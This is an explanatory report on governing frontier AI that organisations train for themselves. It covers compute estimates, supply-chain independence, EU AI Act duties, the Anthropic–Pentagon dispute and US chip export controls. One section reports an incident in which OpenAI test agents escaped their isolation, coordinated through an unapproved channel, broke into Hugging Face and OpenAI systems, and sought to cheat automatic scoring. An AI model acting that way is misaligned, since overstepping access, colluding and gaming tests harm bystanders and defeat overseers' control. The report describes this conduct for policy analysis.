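# Governing frontier AI that an organisation builds for itself

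## What self-built frontier AI is, and how independent its builders are

Self-built frontier AI is a frontier model that an organisation trains for its own use, on hardware it owns rather than rents from a cloud company. A frontier model is a general-purpose model among the most capable of its time. The same model can write software, summarise a contract and answer questions about chemistry. The organisation may be a technology company, a bank, a ministry or an army.

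Much of AI governance works through supply-chain regulation, which places duties on one or both parties to a transaction, such as when a developer sells a model, a manufacturer exports a chip or a data-centre operator rents out its machines. An organisation that made every input itself and sold nothing would never trigger these rules. No organisation does this today, but many are partly independent, and their degree of independence determines which rules can still apply to them.

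### What goes into a frontier model

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) divides the technical inputs into data, algorithms and computing power ("compute" for short), and adds the skilled people who use them. The data are mostly text, code and images. The algorithms are the source code that sets the model's architecture and how it learns. In training, chips pass the data through the model and adjust a very large set of numbers, the weights, until the model's outputs improve. The weights hold what the model has learned, so anyone with a copy of them and enough hardware can run the model.

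Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that this process takes. Its unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. A chip's speed is the number of FLOP it performs per second.

These inputs differ greatly in how easy they are to control. Data, algorithms and weights are information, which costs almost nothing to copy and which many people can use at once. Chips are physical objects that a government can count and stop at a border, and Sastry and colleagues point out that only a few companies can make the advanced ones. Large numbers of chips also need a data centre with cooling, fast networking and a lot of electricity, all of which is hard to hide. Many proposals for AI governance therefore focus on hardware. Sastry and colleagues warn that this approach has limits, since better algorithms reduce the compute needed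 for a given ability, and some narrow but dangerous models need little compute to begin with.

Producing an AI chip involves a chain of companies. A designer such as Nvidia draws up the circuits but owns no factory, so it relies on a foundry, which manufactures chips to other firms' designs. The largest foundry for advanced chips is TSMC in Taiwan. An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked memory chips and mounted close to the processor. Without it, the processor would spend much of its time waiting for data. Samsung and SK hynix in South Korea and Micron in the United States dominate the HBM business. Foundries and memory makers buy their machines from specialised toolmakers. The best-known machine prints the finest circuit patterns with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. It costs about $400 million, and the Dutch company ASML is its only commercial supplier,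 according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk says ASML and other critical semiconductor equipment suppliers will expedite* (2026).

A chokepoint is an input with so few suppliers that controlling them means controlling who can build frontier AI. EUV machines fit this definition best, and advanced foundry work and HBM come close.

### How much hardware a frontier run takes

To give a sense of the quantities, suppose a builder wants to finish a training run in 90 days using Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022 that is still a common yardstick. The run uses 10^26 FLOP, the threshold at which duties begin under some laws.

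The calculation rests on a formula that Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Thomson*, apply to a model of the information company Thomson Reuters:

C = N × L × H × U

Here C is the training compute, N the number of chips, L the length of the run in seconds, and H the peak speed of one chip in FLOP per second. U is the utilisation, the share of that peak achieved in practice. Utilisation stays well below 100% because chips in a large cluster wait for one another and for data. Chen and colleagues measured values between 35% and 85% in different stages of training their smaller model. For the example, 40% is a reasonable round number. An H100 has a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP per second at the numerical precision usual in training.

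1. Ninety days contain 90 × 24 × 60 × 60 = 7,776,000 seconds.
2. At 40% utilisation, one chip performs 0.4 × 10^15 = 4 × 10^14 operations a second.
3. Over the whole run, one chip therefore performs 4 × 10^14 × 7.776 × 10^6 ≈ 3.11 × 10^21 operations.
4. The run needs 10^26 ÷ (3.11 × 10^21) ≈ 32,000 chips.
5. Each chip accounts for about 1.4 kilowatts. Roughly half of this goes to the chip itself, and the rest to its share of the server, the network and the cooling. The site as a whole then draws 32,000 × 1.4 kW ≈ 45 megawatts.

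If the site ran at that level for all 90 days, it would use about 97 gigawatt-hours of electricity.

A builder that doubled the length of the run to 180 days would need half the chips, or 16,000 H100s, and about 22 megawatts. Newer chips also reduce the number needed. Chen and colleagues put the peak speed of Nvidia's B200 at 2.25 × 10^15 FLOP per second, so about 14,000 B200s would be enough for the original 90-day run if the other assumptions stayed the same.

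Training compute can also be calculated from the size of the model and its training data. For a model that uses all its weights on every piece of text, it is about 6 × P × D, where P is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. The factor is six because each weight takes part in about two operations when the model processes a token and about four more to calculate how the weights should be corrected. Such a model with one trillion weights would reach 10^26 FLOP after about 17 trillion tokens. Both methods matter for oversight because the developer knows P and D exactly, while an outsider who knows nothing about the model may still be able to estimate the chips and power used.

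### Four degrees of independence

Builders differ in how much of this they control. It helps to sort them into four degrees.

| Degree | What the builder controls | Whom it still needs | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renter | Its training method, its own data and the resulting weights | A cloud company, for as long as training lasts | Thomson Reuters |
| Chip buyer | The chips and the data centre as well | A chip vendor, up to delivery | xAI |
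| Chip designer | The design of the chips as well | A foundry and the memory makers | Google |
| Full-chain builder | Chip making as well, with its memory and machines | Nobody | None; China's national effort aims at it |

The scale measures only where a builder's inputs come from, not whether it sells the finished model. xAI and Google both sell access to their models, and they appear here because they show what a builder at that degree of independence can do without help.

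A renter does not build its own AI in the sense defined above, since it gets its hardware through a cloud company. Renting still belongs on the scale because the word "sovereign", which suggests independence, has become popular among renters. Thomson Reuters serves lawyers, tax advisers and newsrooms, and Chen and colleagues present its Thomson model as a case of "SovereignAI", by which they mean an organisation's ability to build, deploy and govern its AI independently. The team built Thomson by further training Qwen3.5-397B, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone may download) from the Chinese company Alibaba. It trained the model across several clouds and never had more than 368 B200 chips. The final run lasted three weeks and cost less than $450,000 in chip time, while the whole development cost about $40 million.

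It is debatable whether the result counts as a frontier model. Thomson averaged 78.5 on the company's own set of tests, just behind the best model in the comparison, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, at 79.5. But that average is weighted heavily towards legal, tax and journalism tasks, and in coding Thomson scored 39.9 against Opus's 57.4. The gap in compute is clearer. Training Thomson took about 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP, less than a two-hundredth of the worked example, not counting the compute Alibaba had already used on Qwen. A run of 10^26 FLOP would take between nine and ten years on 368 B200s at 40% utilisation. A renter of this size can adapt a frontier model that someone else has given away, but it could not have produced one.

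Chen and colleagues concede that they still depend on others for hardware and had no say over the data used to train Alibaba's Qwen. They argue that each new version can start from the last one, so the link to Alibaba becomes unimportant after a few rounds. That seems fair for the weights, which nobody can take back, but it doesn't apply to the hardware, which the company has to rent again each time.

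A German project uses the same word differently. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes Soofi S, which its developers trained between March and May 2026 on up to 512 B200s in Deutsche Telekom's Industrial AI Cloud in Munich. They count the location as part of the model's sovereignty, since they trained it in Germany under European rules on operations and data protection. But Nvidia made the chips and helped to build the cloud, so Soofi S is independent of American cloud companies but not of the other suppliers in the chain. The run used about 253,000 chip-hours, which would come to about 2 × 10^24 FLOP even if every chip had run at peak speed throughout. That is about a fiftieth of the compute in the worked example.

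Companies that buy their chips work at a much larger scale than the worked example. In October 2026, Tom's Hardware reported that Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX and its AI business xAI, had announced a training cluster of 440,000 Nvidia chips from the coming "Vera Rubin" generation for mid-2027. That is almost fourteen times as many chips as in the example, and each will be faster than an H100. Musk also expected 2.5 to 3 gigawatts of computing capacity to be running by the end of 2026, roughly sixty times the power the example requires. He has often missed his deadlines, so these figures are best read as plans.

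The main difference between renting and buying chips is how long the builder depends on its supplier. A cloud company can question its customer in the middle of a training run and can switch off the machines. A chip vendor has most of its leverage before delivery. Once 32,000 chips are installed in the buyer's own data centre, the buyer can train one model after another without another purchase, at least until the hardware wears out or becomes too outdated. The buyer will still want spare parts and software updates, which give the vendor some leverage, but much less than a cloud company has.

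Google, the standard example of a chip designer, has trained its Gemini models on its own Tensor Processing Units, which it has developed since the 2010s and which TSMC manufactures. Google could therefore continue training if Nvidia refused to sell to it. If TSMC stopped supplying it, Google could keep using its existing chips but would struggle to get new ones, because few foundries can do the work. It depends on memory suppliers in the same way. Designing its own chips thus frees a company from the most visible supplier, but it still depends on foundries and memory makers, which are narrower chokepoints.

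### Whether anyone controls the whole chain

The most ambitious attempt by private companies is Terafab, a joint venture of SpaceX and Tesla. Musk has described a single complex in Texas that would make, package and test both logic and memory chips. The Standard's *SpaceX and Tesla's Terafab targets 2028 for volume chip production, Musk says* gives the third quarter of 2028 as the target for volume production, though Musk put "big error bars" on that date. A first test chip is due in mid-2027.

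If it all works, Terafab would replace the foundry and the memory makers, which no AI company has done before. It would still fall short of the full chain by the table's standard, because it would depend on Intel's 14A manufacturing process, EUV machines from ASML, and equipment from American and Japanese toolmakers such as Applied Materials, KLA and Tokyo Electron. The Standard reports that when an analyst asked whether SpaceX had ordered EUV machines, Musk did not answer directly and thanked ASML for speeding up deliveries.

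China comes closer to independence, though as a country rather than as an organisation. Huawei, which designs the Ascend line, is the largest Chinese designer of AI chips. Its rotating chairman, Eric Xu, has said that full self-sufficiency in chips is plainly necessary for both the government and the company, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei*, a Russian article that relays The Register. The effort is already well advanced in the home market. In the first half of 2026, Nvidia shipped 678,000 AI chips in China, 44% fewer than a year before, and Huawei shipped 572,000, according to figures from the market researcher IDC reported in *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings* (2026) by the state-run newspaper Global Times. Nvidia's share fell to 34%. Xu claims that Ascend has since overtaken Nvidia in Chinese sales. He may be right, as the IDC figures stop in June, but he relies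 on Huawei's own data, and the company admits that Nvidia's share is hard to establish.

Market share is a poor guide to independence at the frontier, however. Li (2026) reported the shift in July under the title *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*. Companies use chips both to train models and to run finished ones, which is called inference, and less capable chips handle inference more easily than training. In September Inc. Russia, a business news site, wrote that leading Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, still trained on Nvidia hardware and used Chinese chips mainly for inference. This could change soon, as DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips in a data centre in Inner Mongolia. But Huawei has raised the price of that chip by 60%, blaming a component shortage, and ServerNews quotes Xu as conceding that the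 company cannot yet make enough chips even for China.

Memory is the weakest part of China's AI chip supply. The United States bars the three leading makers of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from selling it to China, and as of November 2026 no Chinese manufacturer could produce it in volume, according to Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026). CXMT, the country's largest maker of working memory (DRAM), reportedly has a recent type of HBM in early trial production, but it has no extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines. Huawei says that it designs its own HBM but does not say who makes it, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the supply of its Ascend AI chips depends on Chinese-made memory.

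Some Chinese companies claim more. Global Times' *China's chip push gains momentum* (2026) reports that MetaX, a smaller chip designer, says it builds its C600 processor with an entirely domestic manufacturing process and began mass production in May. In the same article, the economist Liu Gang names advanced manufacturing as a key area where China trails. A country in this position can make AI chips without foreign permission, but fewer and slower ones than it wants. In the formula above, a slower chip means a smaller H, but a builder can make up for it with a larger N or a larger L if it can get the chips and pay for the electricity.

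No single organisation currently controls the whole chain. ASML, which holds the tightest chokepoint, makes lithography machines but no chips or frontier models, and the companies that train frontier models do not make those machines. Every frontier builder has depended on another organisation at some point. For a chip buyer, that may have been years ago, and a rule that works through the supplier comes too late for hardware already delivered.

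### Why unsold AI concerns outsiders

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines internal deployment as making an AI system available for use exclusively within the organisation that developed it. Such a system does real work there, but unlike a product, it has no customers to injure. The paper gives the fullest answer to why anyone outside the organisation should care about it.

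In their account, such systems tend to run with fewer restrictions than the public versions, because a company trusts its own staff more than anonymous users and its researchers often prefer a model that never refuses a request. The systems also get wider permissions, for example to change the company's code or start new training runs. When a company releases a model, users complain, academics test it and journalists write about it, regardless of what the company discloses. Internal use produces none of these warning signs, so regulators learn only what the company tells them. Kwon and Casper add that internal use also affects later products, since a company that lets its best model help with AI research is shaping the systems the public will use a year later.

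When this argument was published in January 2026, it was largely about what might happen. In July, an accident provided evidence for it. OpenAI was running cybersecurity evaluations, which test how well its models can find and exploit weaknesses in software. The models worked as agents, carrying out long series of steps on a computer by themselves, and OpenAI had meant to cut them off from the internet and from each other. They got around both barriers, then broke into parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August, attributes the incident mainly to a research model that the company had never intended to release.

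On the same day, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unapproved channel, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face without any human telling them to. Many had received impossible test tasks, and they appear to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scoring worked so that they could cheat it.

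Hugging Face was a bystander. It had not bought the model or agreed to the test, and a rule about what OpenAI may sell would not have protected it. A released model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did take part, but *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) puts its share at about 5% of the activity, and it was also running in OpenAI's internal tests, with weaker safeguards than customers get. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) states that the guardrails on the company's commercial products would have detected the behaviour as unsafe. If so, the models were more dangerous inside the company than they would have been on sale. But OpenAI is an interested party, and the outside investigators, who spent six days at the company and took no payment, could not test the claim because they had agreed to leave the quality of its safeguards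 out of their inquiry.

A regulator who relied entirely on OpenAI's reports would have learned of the attack after Hugging Face did. Hugging Face made the intrusion public on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, and the company connected its own agents with the attack only the next day. One of its teams had noticed agents leaving messages for each other as early as May, but the people who handled a related security incident in early July had not understood what was going on.

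Ordinary law already covers such a case in part, because Hugging Face can seek damages from whoever broke into its systems, whether or not the model was for sale. A claim for damages comes after the harm, though, and the victim has to find out who was responsible. OpenAI came forward within days, but a less open builder might not have.

The incident does not depend on who owns the hardware, either. OpenAI largely rents its hardware, and has long relied on data centres that belong to partners such as Microsoft. The same tests on its own machines would have carried the same risk, and one fewer company would have been in a position to notice. The agents were also still being tested, so they were not "deployed", even internally, as Kwon and Casper use the word, which is only for systems that already do useful work for the organisation. A duty that began only with internal deployment in that sense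 would not have applied to them.

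## Rules that attach to buying and selling AI

A developer that never sells its model may face less oversight, depending on the rule. Duties that exist only because two parties deal with each other would not arise, but duties that concern the AI itself could still apply.

In all supply-chain regulation, a transaction triggers a duty, the rule names the party who must act, and information usually passes from one party to the other. Four common kinds of rule follow this pattern.

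| Kind of rule | Trigger | Who must act | What passes between the parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU duties along the value chain | A developer puts a model or system on the EU market | The model's developer, then the firm that builds on the model | Technical documentation, instructions for use |
| Usage policy | A customer accepts the seller's terms | The customer, while the seller watches for breaches | Data on how the customer uses the model |
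| Procurement terms | A buyer awards a contract | Mainly the seller | Proof of security, access for testing |
| Liability between supplier and customer | A sale, followed by harm | Whichever party the contract or the law makes responsible | Warranties and warnings before the harm, compensation after it |

### Duties along the European value chain

The EU's AI Act calls an organisation that develops an AI system and puts it on the market a provider, and one that uses the system in its work a deployer. The European Commission gives the example of a company that develops a tool for screening CVs and a bank that uses it. Suppose the company built this tool on another developer's general-purpose model. The duties then run down the chain:

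1. Under Article 53, the model's developer documents the model and gives the tool maker the technical information it needs to build on it. The developer must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data.
2. The tool maker checks its product against the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, which include many recruitment tools. It registers the product in an EU database and writes instructions for use. Article 25 requires the tool maker and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access it needs.
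3. The bank follows the instructions, appoints a competent person to oversee the tool and acts on serious incidents.

Article 25 would also give the bank the provider's duties if it put its own name on the tool or substantially altered it. EU lawmakers have postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 at the earliest, but the duties for general-purpose models already apply. *The EU AI Act* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Slaughter and May, gives 2 August 2026 as the start of the Act's enforcement framework.

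If the bank trains its own model and builds its own screening tool, the duty to inform the next firm in the chain no longer applies, because there is no next firm. The duties for high-risk systems still apply, since they also begin when a provider puts a system into service, which can include the provider's own use. A national market surveillance authority could still enforce them, but no outside tool maker would be asking the bank for information about the model. A tool maker that buys a model has a legal claim to that information and a commercial reason to insist on getting it.

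### Usage policies and monitoring

A usage policy is the part of a seller's terms that prohibits certain uses of a model. If the seller finds out that a customer has broken the policy, it can close the customer's account.

*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), a ruling in a dispute between the AI company Anthropic and the US military, describes three layers of protection around Anthropic's Claude models. Training makes the model more likely to follow human values and intentions. In the commercial version, separate software detects harmful activity as it happens and can sometimes intervene. The usage policy prohibits certain applications by contract.

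Only the first layer, training, stays with the model when it is transferred, because training changes the weights. Monitoring works only where someone runs it and reads the results. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) lists monitoring among the tasks for which only a frontier developer can take primary responsibility, and adds that developers of open-weight models often cannot do it.

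When an organisation uses its own model, no seller's terms of use apply. It can write rules for its staff and monitor how the model is used, as OpenAI monitored the agents that attacked Hugging Face, but no outside company can cut off its access. Criminal law still applies, so a prosecutor can act on fraud whichever model the fraudster uses. But a seller that noticed suspicious requests might alert the police, whereas an organisation using its own model would have to report itself.

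### Procurement terms and liability

Customers set many of the rules when they buy AI. The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a Top Secret facility clearance. The Department and outside cloud companies also test each new Claude model before approving it for operational use. But buyers can use the same power to remove safeguards. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Department to include a clause permitting "any lawful use" in all its contracts for AI services.

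An agency that trains its own model has no vendor to vet and no purchase contract in which to set conditions. Its internal security rules still apply, and its own leadership or the legislature can enforce them. Government contracts may still bind a private company that builds AI for its own use, but only while it wants to sell the government something else. For example, if a shipbuilder designs warships with AI it trained itself, the navy can write conditions on that AI into the contract for the ships.

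Liability can also be divided between supplier and customer only when they are separate parties. A supply contract typically settles who pays when the product fails or the customer misuses it. Ball proposes that developers could volunteer for certification by private bodies that the government authorises and oversees. In return, they would be protected from tort claims (claims for damages by people who have suffered harm) when a customer misuses a model. An organisation without customers would gain nothing from this protection, so it would have little reason to volunteer.

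Outsiders injured by a self-builder's AI can still bring claims against it. Their position improves in one respect, because the same organisation makes and uses the AI and so cannot shift blame to a separate maker or user. But there is no longer a customer who could bring a claim backed by a contract, documentation and records of what the model did. Ball also argues that frontier regulation should apply to firms and cover all the models they develop, including those for internal use. A duty of that kind would apply even if the model were never sold.

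### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Since March 2025, the Department has used Claude Gov, a version for national-security work, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. In July 2025, the Department awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. By January 2026, the usage policy for this work permitted the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. It had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

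According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the conflict began in autumn 2025 with talks about putting Claude on the Department's GenAI.mil platform. The Department demanded that Anthropic drop all restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough to fight without human control, and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate. He offered several times to help the Department move to another vendor.

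On 24 February 2026, Hegseth told Amodei that the Department had many other vendors, none of which would ever hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first treats Claude as a danger to national security and the second treats it as essential to national security.

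Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March, relying on two laws. Anthropic challenged the designation under each law in a separate court.

The Department set out its reasons in a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering. He wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He also objected to terms stricter than the law, and claimed that Anthropic wanted an approval role in operations and had become hostile in the press. The government later moved away from the claim that Anthropic had the access needed to disable or change Claude. The evidence before the California court showed that Anthropic could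 not reach, alter or shut down a deployed model, and could not see the Department's prompts. Claude Gov recorded risk scores for prompts, but Anthropic had no access to them. The two restrictions were therefore written promises that Anthropic had no technical means to enforce.

The courts reached opposite results, largely because the two laws differ. One law, section 3252 of Title 10 of the US Code, defines a supply chain risk as the danger that an adversary will sabotage or otherwise subvert a national-security system. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that Anthropic did not fit this definition and that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism. She cited an email that Michael sent Amodei on 4 March, a day after the formal designation, saying the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s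 blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that she also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors.

The other law is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA), which lets agencies exclude risky suppliers from their contracts and subcontracts. On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the designation under FASCSA by two votes to one. The majority did not find that Anthropic had acted with a bad motive, but it read the Act as not requiring one, so a reasonable fear that Claude might refuse to work during an operation was enough (Steptoe, *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA*, 2026). The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought that FASCSA required malicious intent.

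The majority had modest evidence for this fear. It relied partly on a case in which Claude refused to answer researchers at a government agency. Lin's ruling identifies a 2025 incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version of Claude, and records that Anthropic worked to fix the problem once it knew. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) says the majority also gave weight to Anthropic's role in training the model and its theoretical ability to supply updates. Lin had found that an update means replacing the old model with a new one, which the Department can test beforehand.

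Still, the worry has some basis, because training can build refusals into a model's weights, and a customer can't delete those as it could a restriction in a contract. During the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But Lin noted that the government had conceded Claude was no riskier in this respect than other AI models.

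On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case; the September ruling stands unless the court changes it. Anthropic warned in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government replied on 18 November that the case raises no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse considers a rehearing likely because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

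Michael has not softened his position. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes a CNBC interview of 20 November in which he said Anthropic's terms rule out battlefield management and weapons development. His account of the terms is broader than the two restrictions the California court found in dispute.

### Whether a seller can bind a customer with alternatives

Neither court said the Department had to accept Anthropic's terms. Lin wrote that the Department was free to choose its AI vendor. The litigation concerns how far it may go in excluding or punishing a vendor it has rejected. A seller's terms therefore bind a customer only while the customer prefers the restricted product to every alternative.

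The Department didn't need to build its own model. It could buy from another company, and OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of its break with Anthropic. It could also threaten to compel Anthropic, which a private customer cannot do. Training a model would have been slower and harder than either option. But a customer that already had its own model would have had an even shorter negotiation.

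A seller has more leverage when it offers something that others lack. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that is unusually good at finding weaknesses in software. The president had ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, but the government still discussed working with the company on Mythos. According to news reports cited in Lin's ruling, the National Security Agency and NASA had begun to deploy it. Anthropic kept some leverage because the government could not easily get the same abilities elsewhere, but it would lose that leverage with a customer that could build an equivalent model.

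A buyer can also pressure a seller into dropping its terms and still go ahead with the purchase. In October, 17 former national-security officials urged the D.C. Circuit to reconsider its ruling. According to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, they argued that developers will hesitate to set safeguards if any safeguard the Department dislikes can lead to a designation. The officials took Anthropic's side, and their prediction is untested, but developers do have that incentive. A powerful buyer has little reason to build its own model if sellers give up the terms it objects to.

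### What rules on sellers achieve, and whether they drive buyers to build

For most users of AI, rules on sellers work better than the Pentagon case suggests. Few organisations could assemble the 32,000 chips and 45 megawatts needed for the training run calculated earlier, so nearly everyone who wants a frontier model must get it from one of a few developers. A duty on those developers therefore reaches all their customers at once. The AI Act's rules on marking AI-generated content, for example, apply to the makers of AI systems and not directly to model developers, but Slaughter and May report that system makers are asking their model suppliers for marking tools. They cite Anthropic, which has developed a watermark for text, as an example of a provider making changes worldwide to comply with EU rules.

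A seller that serves many accounts may also recognise the same fraud attempt in several of them, while each customer sees only its own use. The developer knows how it trained and tested the model, and the bank in the European example knows whom its screening tool rejects. Rules along the supply chain can give each company duties that fit what it knows and require the companies to share information with one another.

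The objection is that a rule covering only purchases gives a buyer who dislikes it a reason to build its own AI instead. Economists have long studied this "make or buy" choice. Klotz (2026), in *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited*, reviews the theory for business software. In this theory, buying is usually efficient for standard products, but if a customer has to adapt its whole operation to one supplier, the supplier can exploit that dependence, and building in-house becomes more attractive. Klotz cites a review of 191 articles on outsourcing, in which such specialised investment, strategic importance and uncertainty were the most consistent predictors of the choice. An army that plans its operations with one company's model would score highly on all three.

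Other parts of Klotz's analysis weaken the objection. He concludes that organisations will mostly continue to buy regulated and mission-critical software, even though AI has made programming cheaper. He also notes that companies that use AI tools to write their own software come to depend on the suppliers of those tools. His subject is ordinary business software, which costs far less to make than a frontier model, so his theory shows why a buyer might want to build one but is little help in judging whether it could.

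The Pentagon dispute is evidence that a large buyer will leave a seller over its terms, but the Department turned to another seller instead of building its own model. Thomson Reuters did build a model, though it wanted control over its AI, which is not the same as trying to escape a rule. The model cost $40 million, a fifth of the maximum value of Anthropic's agreement with the Department, so a buyer can stop buying finished models quite cheaply if an adapted open-weight model meets its needs. Cost remains a strong deterrent for a buyer that needs to train a frontier model from scratch.

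An organisation's incentive to build its own AI is likely to be strongest when every seller has to follow the same rule. If only one company refuses a use, the buyer can go to a competitor, as the Pentagon did. If the law required every company to refuse, a buyer with enough money and chips would have more to gain from training its own model. Lawmakers could remove this advantage by applying the same rule to organisations that use AI they have built themselves.

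## Controls on chip sales and chip making

An organisation that trains its own model can ignore model sellers' terms, but it still needs a supply of chips. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips and some chipmaking machines to China since October 2022, and it later added high-bandwidth memory and more types of machine. These rules are also supply-chain regulation, because a sale or shipment triggers them. But they apply at an earlier stage, because a builder that never gets enough chips cannot train a frontier model.

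### Why governments chose chips

Sastry and colleagues name four properties that make computing power easier to control than data, algorithms or finished models. It is detectable, because training at scale takes thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity. It is excludable, because chips are physical objects that a supplier can withhold. It is quantifiable, so companies can report it and officials can check the reports. Its supply chain is also concentrated, with a few firms dominating several steps. They argue that these properties help governments see who is building advanced AI, influence who gets to build it and enforce rules on those who do.

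They wrote this in early 2024, and the properties have only partly held up since. A 45-megawatt data centre is still hard to hide, but shipments of the chips for it are easy to miss. The 32,000 H100s in the worked example would fit into 4,000 eight-chip servers, which a smuggler can spread over many front companies. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* describes a study that found numerical "fingerprints" of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in the weights of leading Chinese open-weight models, although the United States bans the export of Blackwell chips to China. The researchers could look for these traces only because the developers had published the weights, so they could not check a model that an organisation kept to itself in the same way.

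Excluding a company from advanced chips works best before the chips are delivered, as the comparison of renters and chip buyers showed. But a company can still use chips it doesn't own. Chinese companies that could not buy advanced chips rented time on them in Southeast Asia, and in November 2026 the United States issued a rule on remote access to stop this.

ASML is still the only company that sells EUV machines, the most advanced lithography tools. The supply chain for less advanced tools is less concentrated. Chinese factories already own hundreds of older lithography machines, and Chinese toolmakers are winning customers at home.

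### How the law measures a chip

To restrict powerful chips, a government needs a number that separates them from ordinary ones. The American measure is total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = T × b

A chip's total processing performance (TPP) is its peak speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. A multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. It is half as fast with 16-bit numbers, which gives the same TPP (989.5 × 16 = 15,832). Multiplying by the bit length means that whether the controls cover a chip doesn't depend on the precision at which its maker quotes its speed. The strictest category of data-centre chips begins at a TPP of 4,800, or lower if the chip packs its performance into a small area.

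National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) gives approximate values for the main American chips. The figure for the Ascend 950 follows from Huawei's announced speed of 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second.

| Chip | Approximate TPP | Sale to China, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend 950 | 8,000 | Chinese product |
| Nvidia H100 and H200 | 15,832 | US licence possible, but Nvidia has stopped shipping |
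| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | US licence possible |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | US policy is to refuse |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | US policy is to refuse |

A cluster's total TPP is the sum of the TPP of its chips. The cluster in the worked example has 32,000 chips with a TPP of 15,832 each, for a total of about 507 million. But TPP measures only arithmetic performance. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, though its larger and faster memory helps it run large models. Total TPP also doesn't measure whether the chips are connected well enough to train one model together.

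The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs the controls, also had to change the limits in October 2023. A year after the first controls, it had found that chips just outside the limits were nearly as good for training as the restricted ones. Computing power is quantifiable, as Sastry and colleagues claimed, but designers will build chips that fall just outside whatever limits the law sets.

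### Licences for chip buyers

Suppose a company outside the United States wants to buy 32,000 advanced chips for its own data centre. The seller and BIS go through the following steps.

1. The seller checks whether US law covers the chip. It usually does, even if TSMC made the chip in Taiwan. Under the "foreign direct product rule", American controls apply to foreign-made chips if American technology or software went into making them, or into the factory's main equipment. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), the agency calls it extremely challenging to make advanced AI chips any other way.
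2. The seller classifies the chip, mainly by its TPP.
3. It checks the destination. China, Russia, Iran and other countries under a US arms embargo require a licence, as do two further groups of countries. Since 19 November 2026, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil have required one too.
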